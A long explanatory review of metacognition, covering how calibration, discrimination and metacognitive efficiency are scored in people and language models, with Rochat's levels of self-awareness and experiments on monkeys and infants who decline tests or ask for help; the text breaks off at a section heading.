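# Knowing what one knows: how people and language models judge their own knowledge and whether a task can be solved

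## The questions a reasoner can ask about itself, and how its answers are scored

Metacognition is the judging and steering of one's own thinking. A student uses it when she closes the textbook because she thinks she has learned the chapter, and a doctor uses it when he refers a patient to a specialist. Psychologists have studied it experimentally since the 1960s, mostly by asking people to judge their own memories and then testing those memories. Since about 2023, computer scientists have run similar experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys this newer work and finds no agreed definition. Many researchers use the word for any procedure in which a model rereads and revises its own output. Psychologists use it in a narrower sense that is easier to test. In their sense, metacognition involves a self-assessment,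 meaning a judgement of what one knows or whether one will succeed, and an action that depends on that judgement, such as answering, asking for help or giving up.

Suppose a librarian gets three requests. A schoolboy asks for the capital of Finland. She cannot recall the name, but she is sure she would recognize it in a list. A mathematician gives her a 600-digit number that he made by multiplying two primes, and asks her to find the primes. He has the answer, but no known method would let her computer find it in her lifetime. A third visitor asks what year Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo. Napoleon lost the battle, so there is no such year.

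All three leave without an answer, but she should treat them differently. She should ask the schoolboy to wait while she looks at a map, send the mathematician elsewhere, and correct Napoleon's admirer. To tell these cases apart, she has to answer three questions: do I know this, could I solve it, and does it have a solution?

Most combinations of answers are possible. She does not know what 37 times 43 is, but she could work it out in a minute. The factoring problem is solvable in principle, but she cannot solve it in practice. She cannot find a solution that does not exist, but she may also fail to find one that does. Whether she can solve a problem also depends on her tools and time. With the mathematician's slip of paper, she would finish in a second. So a claim that someone "can tell which tasks she can solve" is incomplete until one specifies what she may use and how long she has.

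Whether a solution exists is a fact about the problem, the same for every librarian. It matters to self-assessment because a librarian whose search fails may struggle to tell whether she has forgotten the fact, the problem is too hard for her, or no solution exists. Questions can be unanswerable for reasons other than a false premise. Some leave out information that the answer depends on, such as "How long is the drive from here?" in a letter that doesn't say where the sender is. Others concern facts that nobody knows, such as how many Romans had a cold on the day Caesar died.

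### Judging before, during and after an attempt

A reasoner can ask itself any of these questions before, during or after an attempt. Beforehand, it has only the task and its beliefs about its own abilities. During the attempt, it can also see how well it is doing, and afterwards it can inspect its answer. Its confidence beforehand can therefore help it decide whether to begin and how much effort to set aside, while its confidence afterwards can help it decide whether to submit the answer.

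In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) distinguished prospective from retrospective judgements of human memory and divided the prospective ones by the state of the item judged. Before studying an item, people can estimate how easy it will be to learn. They can estimate whether they will still remember an item that they can recall now. They can also have a feeling of knowing, the judgement that they know an answer they cannot currently recall. These three judgements correlate only weakly with one another, so Nelson and Narens suspected that they draw on somewhat different aspects of memory. If so, skill at one is poor evidence of skill at another, and an experiment that measures confidence only after the person answers cannot show whether they could have predicted the result.

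Even after someone has given an answer, "is this answer right?" and "do I know this?" can have different answers. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which people failed to recall some facts and took the test again with no study in between. On the second test, they recalled the answer to 5% of the questions they had left blank and 29% of those they had answered wrongly. The tentative explanation is that people had sometimes thought of two candidates and given the wrong one. A person who did this can have low confidence in her answer and still be correct that she knows the fact.

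### Monitoring carries information up, control carries decisions down

Nelson and Narens's framework for these judgements divides thinking into two levels. The work itself, such as learning a pair of words or searching memory for a name, happens at the object level. The meta-level holds a model of how that work is going, but the object level has no model of the meta-level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, which updates the model. Control is the flow in the other direction, which starts the work, lets it continue or ends it. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

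Control alone gives no information about how the work is going, so the scheme also needs monitoring, which is logically separate. Either could exist without the other. Nelson and Narens imagine one mechanism that, like a spy, has full information about a system but no influence over it, and another that acts on a system without receiving any feedback.

Studying for a test involves both monitoring and control. A learner sets a target for how well she must know an item, judges how well she knows it now, and keeps studying until her judgement reaches the target. In a 1988 experiment by Nelson and Leonesio, students were told to study each item until they were sure of getting it 100% right, but they later recalled 49%. They may have overestimated how well they knew the items, which would be a fault in monitoring, or they may have lost the motivation to keep studying, which would be a fault in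 control. The result alone doesn't show which, and Nelson and Narens say that the role of motivation still needed study.

Monitoring and control sometimes separate cleanly. Nelson and colleagues tested climbers on Mount Everest and found that altitude made them less likely to give wrong answers but didn't change how many right answers they recalled. Their knowledge had stayed the same, while their threshold for answering had changed. The same distinction matters for a machine that answers when it should abstain, because failures of monitoring and control need different repairs. The failure is one of monitoring if nothing inside the machine distinguishes its errors from its successes, and one of control if something does but the machine answers anyway.

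Nelson and Narens treat a person's report about their own memory as a piece of behaviour, to compare with what the person can later do. They liken introspection to a telescope. Early astronomers trusted the telescope and described what they saw through it, but Nelson and Narens take the attitude of a specialist in optics, who points it at known objects to study where it distorts. Researchers can likewise score a language model's self-assessments against its results without first deciding whether it has anything like an inner life.

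### What a language model is, and where to read its confidence

A language model is a large neural network, a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in a text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because of this random choice, called sampling, the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens are picked. Developers first train the network to predict huge quantities of existing text. They then fine-tune it into an assistant that answers questions, by training it further on selected examples or with rewards for good output. Many recent models write out their reasoning before the final answer. The network takes in this reasoning as part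 of the text, so it can change the answer, but it may not accurately describe how the network computed that answer. Between input and output, the network also produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called internal activations, which researchers with access to the network can record.

This gives several places to look for confidence. The simplest is stated confidence: one asks the model for a number. Stated numbers tend to bunch, however. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, cites a finding that more than 78% of such ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on just three round values. Cacioli, an independent researcher, instead uses the probabilities that the network gave to the tokens of its own answer, averaging their logarithms so that long answers do not suffer for their length:

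confidence = (1/L) × Σ log p(token given all the tokens before it), for an answer of L tokens

This measure varies smoothly, but, as Cacioli concedes, it reflects fluency, and a model can be fluent for reasons other than being right.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) puts the factual question and the question of whether the model knows the answer in separate sessions, so that the model cannot judge by looking at what it has just written. It then compares the probabilities of the replies "Yes" and "No" using P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). A fourth option is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property such as "this answer is right" from the model's internal activations. These measures may disagree, so a result about one may not hold for the others.

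### Calibration and discrimination

For each of n answers, let c be the confidence in the answer, between 0 and 1, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the answers that a reasoner gives at 80%, 80% are right. The crudest check on it is overconfidence:

overconfidence = mean of c − mean of y

If mean confidence minus accuracy is negative, the reasoner is underconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) put several sets of questions to eleven models, which newer ones have since replaced. The models' mean stated confidence was 88% and they answered 79% of questions correctly, so their overconfidence was 0.09. They were more overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect.

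Because errors in opposite directions cancel in that average, researchers also compute the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin regardless of its sign, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

expected calibration error = Σ over bins of (answers in bin / n) × |share right in bin − mean confidence in bin|

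Michael and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%, so that claims of certainty stand apart.

The Brier score dispenses with bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = mean of (c − y)²

Zero is perfect, and a reasoner who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Discrimination means giving higher confidence to the cases one gets right than to those one gets wrong. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold moves down the scale. As Park and colleagues also explain, the area is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

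AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The score depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would not change it.

Suppose two reasoners, A and B, answer the same ten questions and each gets seven right. A reports 70% confidence in every answer. B reports 90% confidence in the seven right answers and 60% in the three wrong ones.

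| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.25 |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.11 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.115 |

A's answers all fall in a single bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the calibration error is zero. All 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21.

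B's answers fall into two bins. The seven in the upper bin have confidence 0.9 and accuracy 1, a gap of 0.1. The three in the lower bin have confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0, a gap of 0.6. The calibration error is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25. Mean confidence is 0.81, so overconfidence is only 0.11, because B's underconfidence on the right answers offsets part of its overconfidence on the wrong ones. A single bin for everything from 50% upward would also give a calibration error of 0.11, so results from studies with different bins are not strictly comparable. In all 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence. The Brier score is (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.115.

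A scores perfectly on calibration error and B scores poorly. Yet anyone who had to act on the answers would prefer B, because ignoring every answer with less than 75% confidence would leave seven, all of them right. A's confidence numbers don't help anyone choose which answers to trust. Cacioli makes the same point with a similar imaginary pair and concludes that the calibration error "rewards the wrong model".

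Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Someone who has watched B before can read "90%" as "certain" and "60%" as "wrong", which removes B's calibration error on these questions. Reinterpreting A's numbers can't add a distinction that A never made. Nelson and Narens had noticed in human data that confidence can rank a person's answers perfectly and still be too high throughout, and they cite with approval a 1977 judgement by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff that discrimination is the more fundamental of the two. That seems right when past results are available to make the correction. A user who sees a stated 90% for the first time has no such record, so she depends on calibration.

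The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It equals a term for miscalibration, minus a term for how much accuracy differs between the groups of answers, plus a term for the uncertainty in the questions themselves, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both reasoners. For A the first two terms are zero, so its score is 0.21. For B they are 0.115 and 0.21, so its discrimination cancels the uncertainty and leaves a score of 0.115, all of it from miscalibration. The Brier score is a fair overall measure, but it doesn't show how much calibration and discrimination each contributed.

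Real systems can come out looking like A. Park and colleagues asked three commercial models of the previous generation trivia questions and, separately, whether they knew the answers. By the share of questions on which the claim to know matched the result, Gemini 3 Flash came first, at 91%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 last, at 82%. But Gemini had answered "yes" to 96% of the questions and was right on 93%, so the two would have matched most of the time whatever it knew about itself. To correct for this, Park and colleagues take the rate of "yes" on questions the model got right (the hit rate) and on questions it got wrong (the false-alarm rate), convert both to positions on a normal curve and subtract:

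d′(type 2) = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Zero means the claims carry no information. Gemini now came last at 0.68, and Claude (0.95) was just ahead of GPT-5.2 (0.94). The published percentages imply that Gemini claimed to know about 97% of the answers it got right and about 88% of those it got wrong. For Claude, it was about 84% and 53%.

### Separating self-assessment from skill at the task

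AUROC is not affected by bias, meaning a habit of high or low confidence, but it still changes with performance on the task, as *The future of metacognition research* notes. *How to measure metacognition* considers the extreme case of a person who must choose between two options and cannot tell them apart. Half of her choices are right by luck, and no amount of self-knowledge could pick them out, because nothing distinguishes them from the wrong ones. Skill at the task therefore limits how well people can assess themselves, and someone with a low AUROC may be bad at judging herself or may only be facing a hard task.

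Psychologists distinguish bias, sensitivity and efficiency. Bias is a person's general level of confidence, sensitivity is how well their confidence discriminates between their correct and incorrect answers, and efficiency is their sensitivity relative to what their skill allows. These distinctions matter because a person can be underconfident and still discriminate well, as *Metacognitive efficiency in learned value-based choice* notes.

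The standard way to get at efficiency comes from signal detection theory, a body of mathematics for decisions under noise. Imagine a task in which a faint pattern is sometimes present on a screen. Each trial leaves the viewer with an amount of evidence, which scatters around one average when the pattern is there and around a lower one when it is not. The distance between the averages, in units of the scatter, is d′, and it measures skill at the task. Someone who bases her confidence on exactly this evidence, with nothing lost on the way, will be confident on right and wrong trials in a proportion that one can calculate from d′. The method then runs this calculation backwards. From the confidence that the viewer actually reported, one works out what d′ an ideal self-assessor would have needed to produce it, and this value is meta-d′. The ratio of the two is the M-ratio:

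M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If a viewer has a d′ of 2 and her confidence looks like that of an ideal self-assessor with a d′ of 1.4, the ratio is 0.7. The usual interpretation is that she used only part of the available information when judging herself, and that a ratio of 1 would mean she used all of it. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* explains the assumptions behind the calculation, chiefly that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width.

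Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on six large sets of human data. To check validity, he lowered some confidence ratings for right answers and raised some for wrong ones, and every measure fell as it should. He also compared easy and hard versions of the same tasks. Meta-d′ and AUROC were higher on the easier versions by more than two standard deviations on average. The M-ratio, which divides meta-d′ by d′, was lower by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, which suggests that it slightly overcorrects for difficulty. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ overcorrected more. *Measuring metacognitive performance* had similarly found, using simulations and other data, that the ratio still depends on skill, though much less than the difference does.

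The M-ratio's larger weakness is its reliability. In the one dataset that tested people on several days, Rahnev found that people's M-ratios on different days agreed poorly, with a correlation of 0.42 for 400 trials a day and 0.16 for 50. Ranking individuals by M-ratio is therefore risky, though group averages can still be informative. Simpler measures such as AUROC were steadier from day to day, but they depend on task performance, which is itself steady, so part of their stability may not come from self-assessment. Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as a default because nothing is clearly better, and he advises using several measures together. He also warns against treating a ratio below 1 as proof that information was lost between the decision and the confidence rating, since mixing easy and hard trials can also shift the ratio. All his data come from two-choice visual perception tasks.

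*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends using the meta-d′ framework on AI systems whenever possible, while acknowledging recent doubts about the ratio of meta-d′ to d′. Cacioli argues that the framework can't be used for open questions. A model that answers "Which city does this singer come from?" is not choosing between two options, so there is no d′ to divide by. If the method is applied to such data anyway, both quantities are computed from the same table of confidence against correctness, and their ratio is close to 1 for any model. Cacioli had used the ratio in an earlier version of the same paper and dropped it for this reason. The objection seems sound, but it doesn't rule out using meta-d′ for models on true two-choice tasks.

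Cacioli instead uses a measure from information theory, the fraction by which knowing a reasoner's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right. Reasoner A above would score 0 and reasoner B would score 1. Four small open models scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on trivia questions. Confidence was most informative in the least accurate model (48% right) and least informative in the most accurate (63%). The measure ranked the models in the same order as the accuracy each gained by withholding its least confident answers. With four models, that match would occur by chance one time in 24, and AUROC ranks the models the same way on these data, so these results don't yet show what the new measure adds.

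Cacioli's paper also shows how errors in marking answers can distort any score in this field. In earlier versions of the paper, the marking program missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mostly because it failed to recognise a correct name inside a longer sentence. After the correction, the model whose confidence had been the most informative of the four fell to third place. A model that is confident about a right answer looks overconfident if that answer is marked wrong, and none of the scoring formulas can detect the error.

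## Rochat's claim about self-awareness, and whether self-assessment needs it

Researchers can score a self-assessment without asking what sort of self produced it. Philippe Rochat, a developmental psychologist at Emory University, opens *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life* (2003) by calling self-awareness "arguably the most fundamental issue in psychology". This line can seem to support the view that knowing what one knows depends on a more basic awareness of oneself.

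In this line, Rochat ranks self-awareness as a topic of research. A topic can be fundamental to psychology even if other mental abilities don't depend on it, so the line doesn't show that a child must be self-aware before she can tell which problems she can solve. Rochat also doesn't argue for the ranking. He compares self-awareness with no other topic and goes straight to his paper's question, which is when and how children become aware of themselves.

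### Five levels of self-awareness

Rochat describes five levels of self-awareness, above a level 0 with none, and illustrates them with mirrors. At level 0, the viewer mistakes the reflection for an extension of the surrounding world. A canary sings to it, and a monkey threatens it as if it were a stranger. Adults briefly drop to this level when their own reflection startles them.

At level 1, which Rochat calls differentiation, an infant distinguishes its own body from everything else. He thinks infants can do this from birth. Newborns turn their head and mouth towards a touch on the cheek, a response called rooting. Rochat and a colleague, Hespos, found that day-old infants rooted more to an experimenter's finger than to their own hand. Rochat's explanation is that a baby who touches her own face feels the touch twice, in the hand and in the cheek, and nothing else in her experience feels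 like that.

By the end of the second month, infants also have a sense of where their body is in relation to other things (level 2, situation). In one experiment, infants sucked on a pacifier that produced sounds. Sometimes the pitch rose and fell with the pressure of their sucking, and sometimes it varied at random. Two-month-olds sucked differently in the two conditions, but newborns did not.

The mark test measures Level 3, identification. An experimenter secretly puts a yellow sticker on a child's forehead and places the child in front of a mirror. From about 18 months, children reach for their own forehead. Infants of 5 to 6 months already look longer at a video of another baby than at one of themselves, but Rochat doesn't count this as identification, because an infant can find a face familiar without taking it to be her own.

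At level 4, permanence, which begins at about age 3, children recognize themselves as they were at other times. Three-year-olds who see a live video of themselves with a sticker on their head tend to reach for the sticker, but they don't reach when they watch the same video three minutes later. One three-year-old girl correctly named herself and the sticker, then asked why the girl on the screen was wearing her shirt. Most children are about 4 before they answer "me" when asked who is on the television.

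At level 5, around ages 4 to 5, children can imagine how other people see and judge them. Rochat calls this level "meta-cognitive", which is easy to confuse with metacognition in the sense of judging and steering one's own thinking. His level concerns how others see the self, and its typical emotions are pride and shame. A boy at the blackboard can have no idea whether he knows the answer and still be painfully aware that his classmates are watching him.

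Rochat comes closer to self-assessment in one passage, where he argues that a child who understands that someone else's belief is false must also understand that her own is right. But the child is thinking about a belief she is already sure of. Self-assessment requires picking out the beliefs she should doubt, and Rochat reports no experiment on that.

### Infants who reach less when they might fall

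Some of Rochat's evidence for level 2 has more to do with whether a task can be solved. Infants start reaching for objects at about 4 months, long before they can sit steadily, so leaning towards a toy can make them fall over. Rochat and his colleagues found that among infants of 4 to 6 months, those who sat poorly were less inclined to reach for an object placed at the same reachable distance. In another study, they strapped weights to the wrists of infants who sat about equally well. The weights shifted the infants' centre of mass and made balancing harder, and the infants reached less, even though they could still move their arms easily.

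The object was within reach in principle, but infants differed in whether their bodies allowed them to get it safely, and their decisions followed that difference. So, at least for reaching, something like the ability to judge in advance whether one can solve a task appears a year before children pass the mark test.

A feeling of unsteadiness could have held the infants back without any thought like "I would fall". Rochat himself classes self-awareness at this age as implicit, meaning that infants show it in perception and action without words or symbols. Sensing one's balance is also very different from judging one's memory or arithmetic. An infant who adjusts her reaching to her posture may have no comparable signal for whether she remembers where her toy is.

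### Self-unity as the "ground zero" of learning

Rochat later made the stronger claim that infants are born with a sense of self-unity, meaning an embodied sense of being one organized entity among others (*Self-Unity as Ground Zero of Learning and Development*, 2019). He calls this the "ground zero" of learning and development and says that infants could not develop as they do without it.

Most of the paper presents evidence that newborns have such a sense. Newborns bring their hands to their mouths in a coordinated way, opening the mouth before the hand arrives. In one experiment, a brush stroked the cheeks of infants between 12 and 100 hours old while they watched two faces that were also being stroked. They preferred the face where the strokes matched those on their own cheek, but not when the faces were upside down. In another, infants between 2 and 11 weeks old pulled their heads back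 from an expanding shadow that looked like an object about to hit them, but not when the object seemed to be moving away or about to miss.

This is fairly good evidence against the older view that newborns cannot tell themselves from their surroundings, but much weaker evidence that learning depends on this ability. An ability can be present from birth without being what makes learning possible, and nobody can compare normal newborns with otherwise similar ones who lack self-unity. Rochat's main argument that it is necessary is that it is hard to conceive of consciousness developing any other way. He also says that researchers are still far from a causal explanation of how later forms of self-awareness develop.

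Rochat also suggests that people who build learning machines could get ideas from the evidence on newborns, but he does not say that a machine without self-unity could not learn. If his claim were extended to every learner, it would have to account for language models, which learn a great deal from text without having a body. Even if all learning required self-unity, self-assessment would require it only in the same sense that learning to ride a bicycle would.

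### The argument from "I know this"

Neither paper argues that self-assessment in particular needs self-awareness. Someone who believes that it does could argue as follows:

1. To judge "I know this" is to judge oneself.
2. Judging oneself requires self-awareness.
3. So accurate self-assessment requires self-awareness.

"Judging oneself" can mean acting on a signal that carries information about oneself or having a thought about oneself, so the two premises are less like definitions than they sound. A car's fuel gauge gives information about that car because it is connected to that car's tank, but nothing in the gauge represents the car or distinguishes it from other cars. An animal could likewise have an internal signal that rises and falls with the strength of its memories, and could act on it without any thought about itself. Its choices would then accurately reflect what it knows, although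 it never made a judgement of the form "I know this". If some animals work this way, the first premise is false of them.

The second premise has a similar problem, because "self-awareness" can mean several things. In the weakest sense, a newborn already has it if she roots less when her own hand touches her cheek than when someone else's does. In stronger senses, children don't develop it until 18 months or 4 years. Using a weaker sense makes the premise more plausible but the conclusion less informative.

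### Monkeys that decline memory tests

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, ran what became the standard experiment on this question. A monkey saw a picture on a screen and, after a delay, could either take a test or decline it. The test was to pick out the same picture from several. If the monkey chose correctly, it got a food it liked very much, and if it chose wrongly, it got nothing. Declining always earned it a food it liked less. The monkey had to decide before it saw the test pictures, and on some trials it could not decline.

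The forced tests make the experiment informative because a monkey that declined at random would do equally well on forced and chosen tests. Hampton's monkeys did better on the tests they chose. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* also recounts that the monkeys declined more often after long delays, when they were more likely to have forgotten, and that their accuracy on the tests they accepted stayed high.

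Later experiments found similar abilities with other methods. The same paper describes one by Kornell, Son and Terrace, in which monkeys took the memory test first and then bet on their answer. A high bet won a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while a low bet won a small reward either way. The monkeys bet high more often after right answers than after errors. *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025) tested six monkeys and found that their judgements were accurate both during the delay and at the time of the test.

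Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, found that the monkeys' choices generalized to new conditions. They tested this because the monkeys might have merely learned which kinds of trial bring little reward. For example, a monkey that had learned to decline after any long wait would look as if it were monitoring its memory. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a 2024 review, reports that monkeys also tend to decline when the experimenter has shown them no picture to remember, which a rule about long waits would not explain.

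### Carruthers's explanation without a self

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that such behaviour is flexible but denies that it involves thoughts about one's own mind. In *Meta-cognition in Animals* (2008), he explains it by the strengths of ordinary beliefs and desires. A monkey with a faint memory of the picture has only a weak expectation of getting the better food, so its desire for the certain, less attractive food is stronger. When two options attract it about equally, it hesitates, and the unpleasant feeling of hesitation can push it towards a safer option. These states are all about pictures and food, and none of them represents the monkey's memory or the monkey itself.

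The results on generalization do not refute Carruthers's explanation. They are evidence against a learned rule about delays or particular pictures, but his explanation depends on the strength of the memory itself, and a faint memory is also faint in a new task. Hampton's design rules out a simple version in which the monkey declines the test because two pictures on the screen attract it equally, since the monkey chose before the test pictures appeared. The design does not rule out the version in which a faint memory produces a weak expectation of reward.

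Hampton has not accepted the sceptical reading, and writes in a later review that some of the metacognition in monkeys seems to be based on introspection of private mental states (Hampton, 2019). Part of the dispute is about words, since both sides can agree that something in the monkey varies with the strength of its memory and influences its choice. That is enough for monitoring and control in the functional sense. It is hard to tell from choices alone whether the monkey also represents its own memory, because both explanations predict nearly the same choices.

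The argument from "I know this" has a problem whether Carruthers or Hampton is right. If Carruthers is right, monkeys can tell strong memories from weak ones without judging themselves, so the first premise fails. If Hampton is right, monkeys judge their own memories. But Rochat uses monkeys confronting a mirror as an example of level 0, so the second premise fails for the kind of self-awareness that mirrors reveal.

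One reasonable objection is that mirrors are a poor test, and that monkeys may be self-aware in ways a mirror does not reveal. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, also question treating mirror tests as the only criterion. Monkeys surely distinguish their own bodies from other things, as newborns do. But if the second premise requires only that, the argument gives no reason to expect that a reasoner needs a toddler's self-recognition, or any more elaborate idea of itself, to know what it knows.

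### Infants who ask for help and preschoolers who claim to know

Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don’t know*, adapted Hampton's experiment for 80 infants of about 20 months. The experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, and after a delay of 3 to 12 seconds the infant pointed to where she thought it was. On "impossible" trials, a curtain kept her from seeing where the toy went. During training, only half of the infants learned that they could look at their parent, who would then push the correct box forward.

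Infants who had learned to ask for help pointed correctly 66% of the time, against 56% in the control group. The difference came from fewer wrong answers, since both groups gave right answers on about the same share of all trials. The infants who could ask for help did so more often on impossible trials and, when they had seen the toy disappear, after longer delays. On the trials where they had seen it disappear, they were right 69% of the time, against 57% for the control group.

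The effect is modest and depends on the infants who asked for help. Fourteen of the 40 never asked, and they did no better than the control group. The researchers also left out 51 other infants, 21 of them because they didn't point to a box during training.

Goupil and colleagues consider two explanations that don't involve self-monitoring. The infants might have learned from rewards which trials to avoid, but they had at most two trials at each level of difficulty, and they asked for help no more often as the session went on. Or they might have turned to their parent automatically whenever no answer came to mind. But infants in the control group, who also sometimes looked at their parent, did so no more often on hard trials than on easy ones, which counts against this explanation.

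The second reply is weaker than the first. Nobody had taught the control infants that looking at a parent brings help. The other infants learned it on impossible trials, when they had no memory of where the toy was. They could have learned to look at their parent whenever no location came to mind, and that habit would also have worked when they forgot. The habit depends on what the infant remembers, so it is useful self-assessment, but it need not include the thought "I don't know". Carruthers could explain it much as he explains the monkeys' behavior.

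At 20 months, many of these infants would also pass the mark test, so the experiment can't separate self-assessment from self-recognition. It does suggest that help-seeking comes before levels 4 and 5. Two studies of younger infants are more useful. Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise, in *I don't know but I know who to ask*, found that 12-month-olds turned to the better-informed of two adults, and only when they needed information. Gweon and Schulz studied 16-month-olds who couldn't make a toy work. The infants asked for help more often when the evidence suggested that they were doing something wrong than when it suggested that the toy was broken.

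The study by Gweon and Schulz is probably the best evidence for the first premise. A signal of memory strength can't show whether a failure is one's own fault. To tell "I can't do this" from "this can't be done", an infant seems to need some representation of herself as a possible cause of the failure. This representation may be minimal, such as an expectation that someone else's hands would succeed where hers failed. It also appears before children usually pass the mark test.

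Preschool children provide the opposite case. In *Escape from metaignorance* (2012), Rohwer, Kloo and Perner asked children aged 3 to 7 whether they knew what was in a box. Even the three-year-olds answered correctly when they had watched a toy go in or had no idea what might be inside. In another version, the experimenter showed the children two toys, then put one in the box out of their sight. Many of the younger children claimed to know which toy it was, and only those older than about 5 reliably said they didn't.

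By 4, most children recognize themselves in a video from a few minutes earlier, so self-awareness at Rochat's fourth level doesn't guarantee accurate self-assessment. This doesn't contradict the argument, which is only that self-awareness is necessary for self-assessment. But it does mean that evidence of self-awareness is poor evidence of accurate self-assessment.

Toddlers seek help sensibly, so it is odd that four-year-olds claim knowledge they lack. Goupil and colleagues suspect that earlier studies underestimated young children by relying on what they say about their own minds. That can't fully explain the difference, because the children in the 2012 study used the word "know" correctly in the two easier versions. A child who has seen both toys can name one, and she may mistake having a possible answer for knowing the answer. Adults can make a similar mistake when a question merely feels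 familiar.

Saying "I know" correctly requires a concept of knowledge and the ability to apply it to oneself, so both premises are more plausible for judgements stated in words than for choices. The argument may therefore hold for stated judgements, but it does not hold for self-assessment in general, because an animal or infant can act on its uncertainty without being able to report it.

Defending the argument by reserving "self-assessment" for judgements that involve a subject of experience would not change how often monkeys decline the tests they would fail, and the practical value of knowing when to stop depends on that. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova makes a related move about introspection in language models, and she may be right about introspection. She rejects a "lightweight" account, on which a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that lets them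 guide its behaviour, arguing that it leaves out what is essential to genuine introspection.

### What papers on language models mean by self-awareness

Papers on language models use "self-awareness" and related terms to mean different things. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced the SelfAware dataset and measured "self-knowledge" by whether models recognized unanswerable or unknowable questions. But a model could pass by learning what such questions look like and still be unable to tell which answerable questions it would get wrong. *From Imitation to Introspection* (2024) set out functional definitions of self-consciousness for language models and tested ten leading models of the time against them. Neither self-knowledge nor self-consciousness, as these papers use the terms, corresponds to a level in Rochat's scheme.

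More recent work treats metacognition and self-awareness as separate abilities but does not distinguish them consistently. Li and colleagues write in their review that self-awareness is a source of information essential to metacognition, which is close to the second premise above, but in a diagram caption they write that metacognition gives rise to self-awareness. They also list awareness of the boundaries of one's knowledge as part of self-awareness. Self-assessment then involves self-awareness by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

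*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test that all four of the review's authors later helped to build, has the same problem. It defines metacognition as taking one's cognition as an object and self-awareness as taking oneself as an object, a definition it attributes to the psychologists Duval and Wicklund. Yet both parts of the test use difficult questions from the same two sources, and both ask the model to assess itself. Giving its confidence in an answer as a percentage counts towards metacognition, while answering "yes" or "no" to whether it knows how to solve the problem counts towards self-awareness. The rest of the self-awareness score comes from different tasks, such as recognizing text that the model wrote and giving the same answer each time to a question about its favourite ice cream. A model's self-awareness score on this test is therefore weak evidence of whether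 it has anything like what toddlers acquire at 18 months.

Some papers do build on child development. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) matches the stages of a proposed test for chatbots to a six-level model of children's self-awareness, and calls the match a preliminary sketch. *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Robots* (2025) summarizes Rochat's five levels fairly and says researchers commonly use them to analyse a minimal self in machines. It then defines its own four dimensions for a robot: awareness of its surroundings, what kind of thing it is, its size and shape, and how it can move.

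This goes beyond Rochat's text, which describes an order in which abilities appear in children and gives no reason to expect the same order, or the same connections between abilities, in a robot. The robot's dimensions of self-awareness also differ from his levels. A child at level 3 recognizes that the reflection is her, whereas a robot can work out what kind of thing it is without recognizing itself in anything. The closest match is awareness of how the robot can move, which resembles the reaching infants' sensitivity to their own bodies. The paper does not use Rochat to argue that a machine must be self-aware before it can judge what it knows.

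*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) offers a better way to read such claims. It notes that papers on language models often use "metacognition" for things that match the psychological concept only loosely, and for each finding it asks what the model monitors, how researchers know this, and whether the monitoring affects what the model does next. These questions apply equally well to monkeys and infants, and researchers can answer them without first deciding whether monkeys, infants or models are self-aware.

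## How people judge whether they know something

The librarian who could not recall the capital of Finland, but was sure she would recognize it, had a feeling of knowing. At its strongest, this is the feeling that a word is on the tip of one's tongue. It is puzzling because she has no name in mind to check. Either she can detect a memory that she can't retrieve, or she is inferring from something else that she probably knows the name.

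### Hart's test of the feeling

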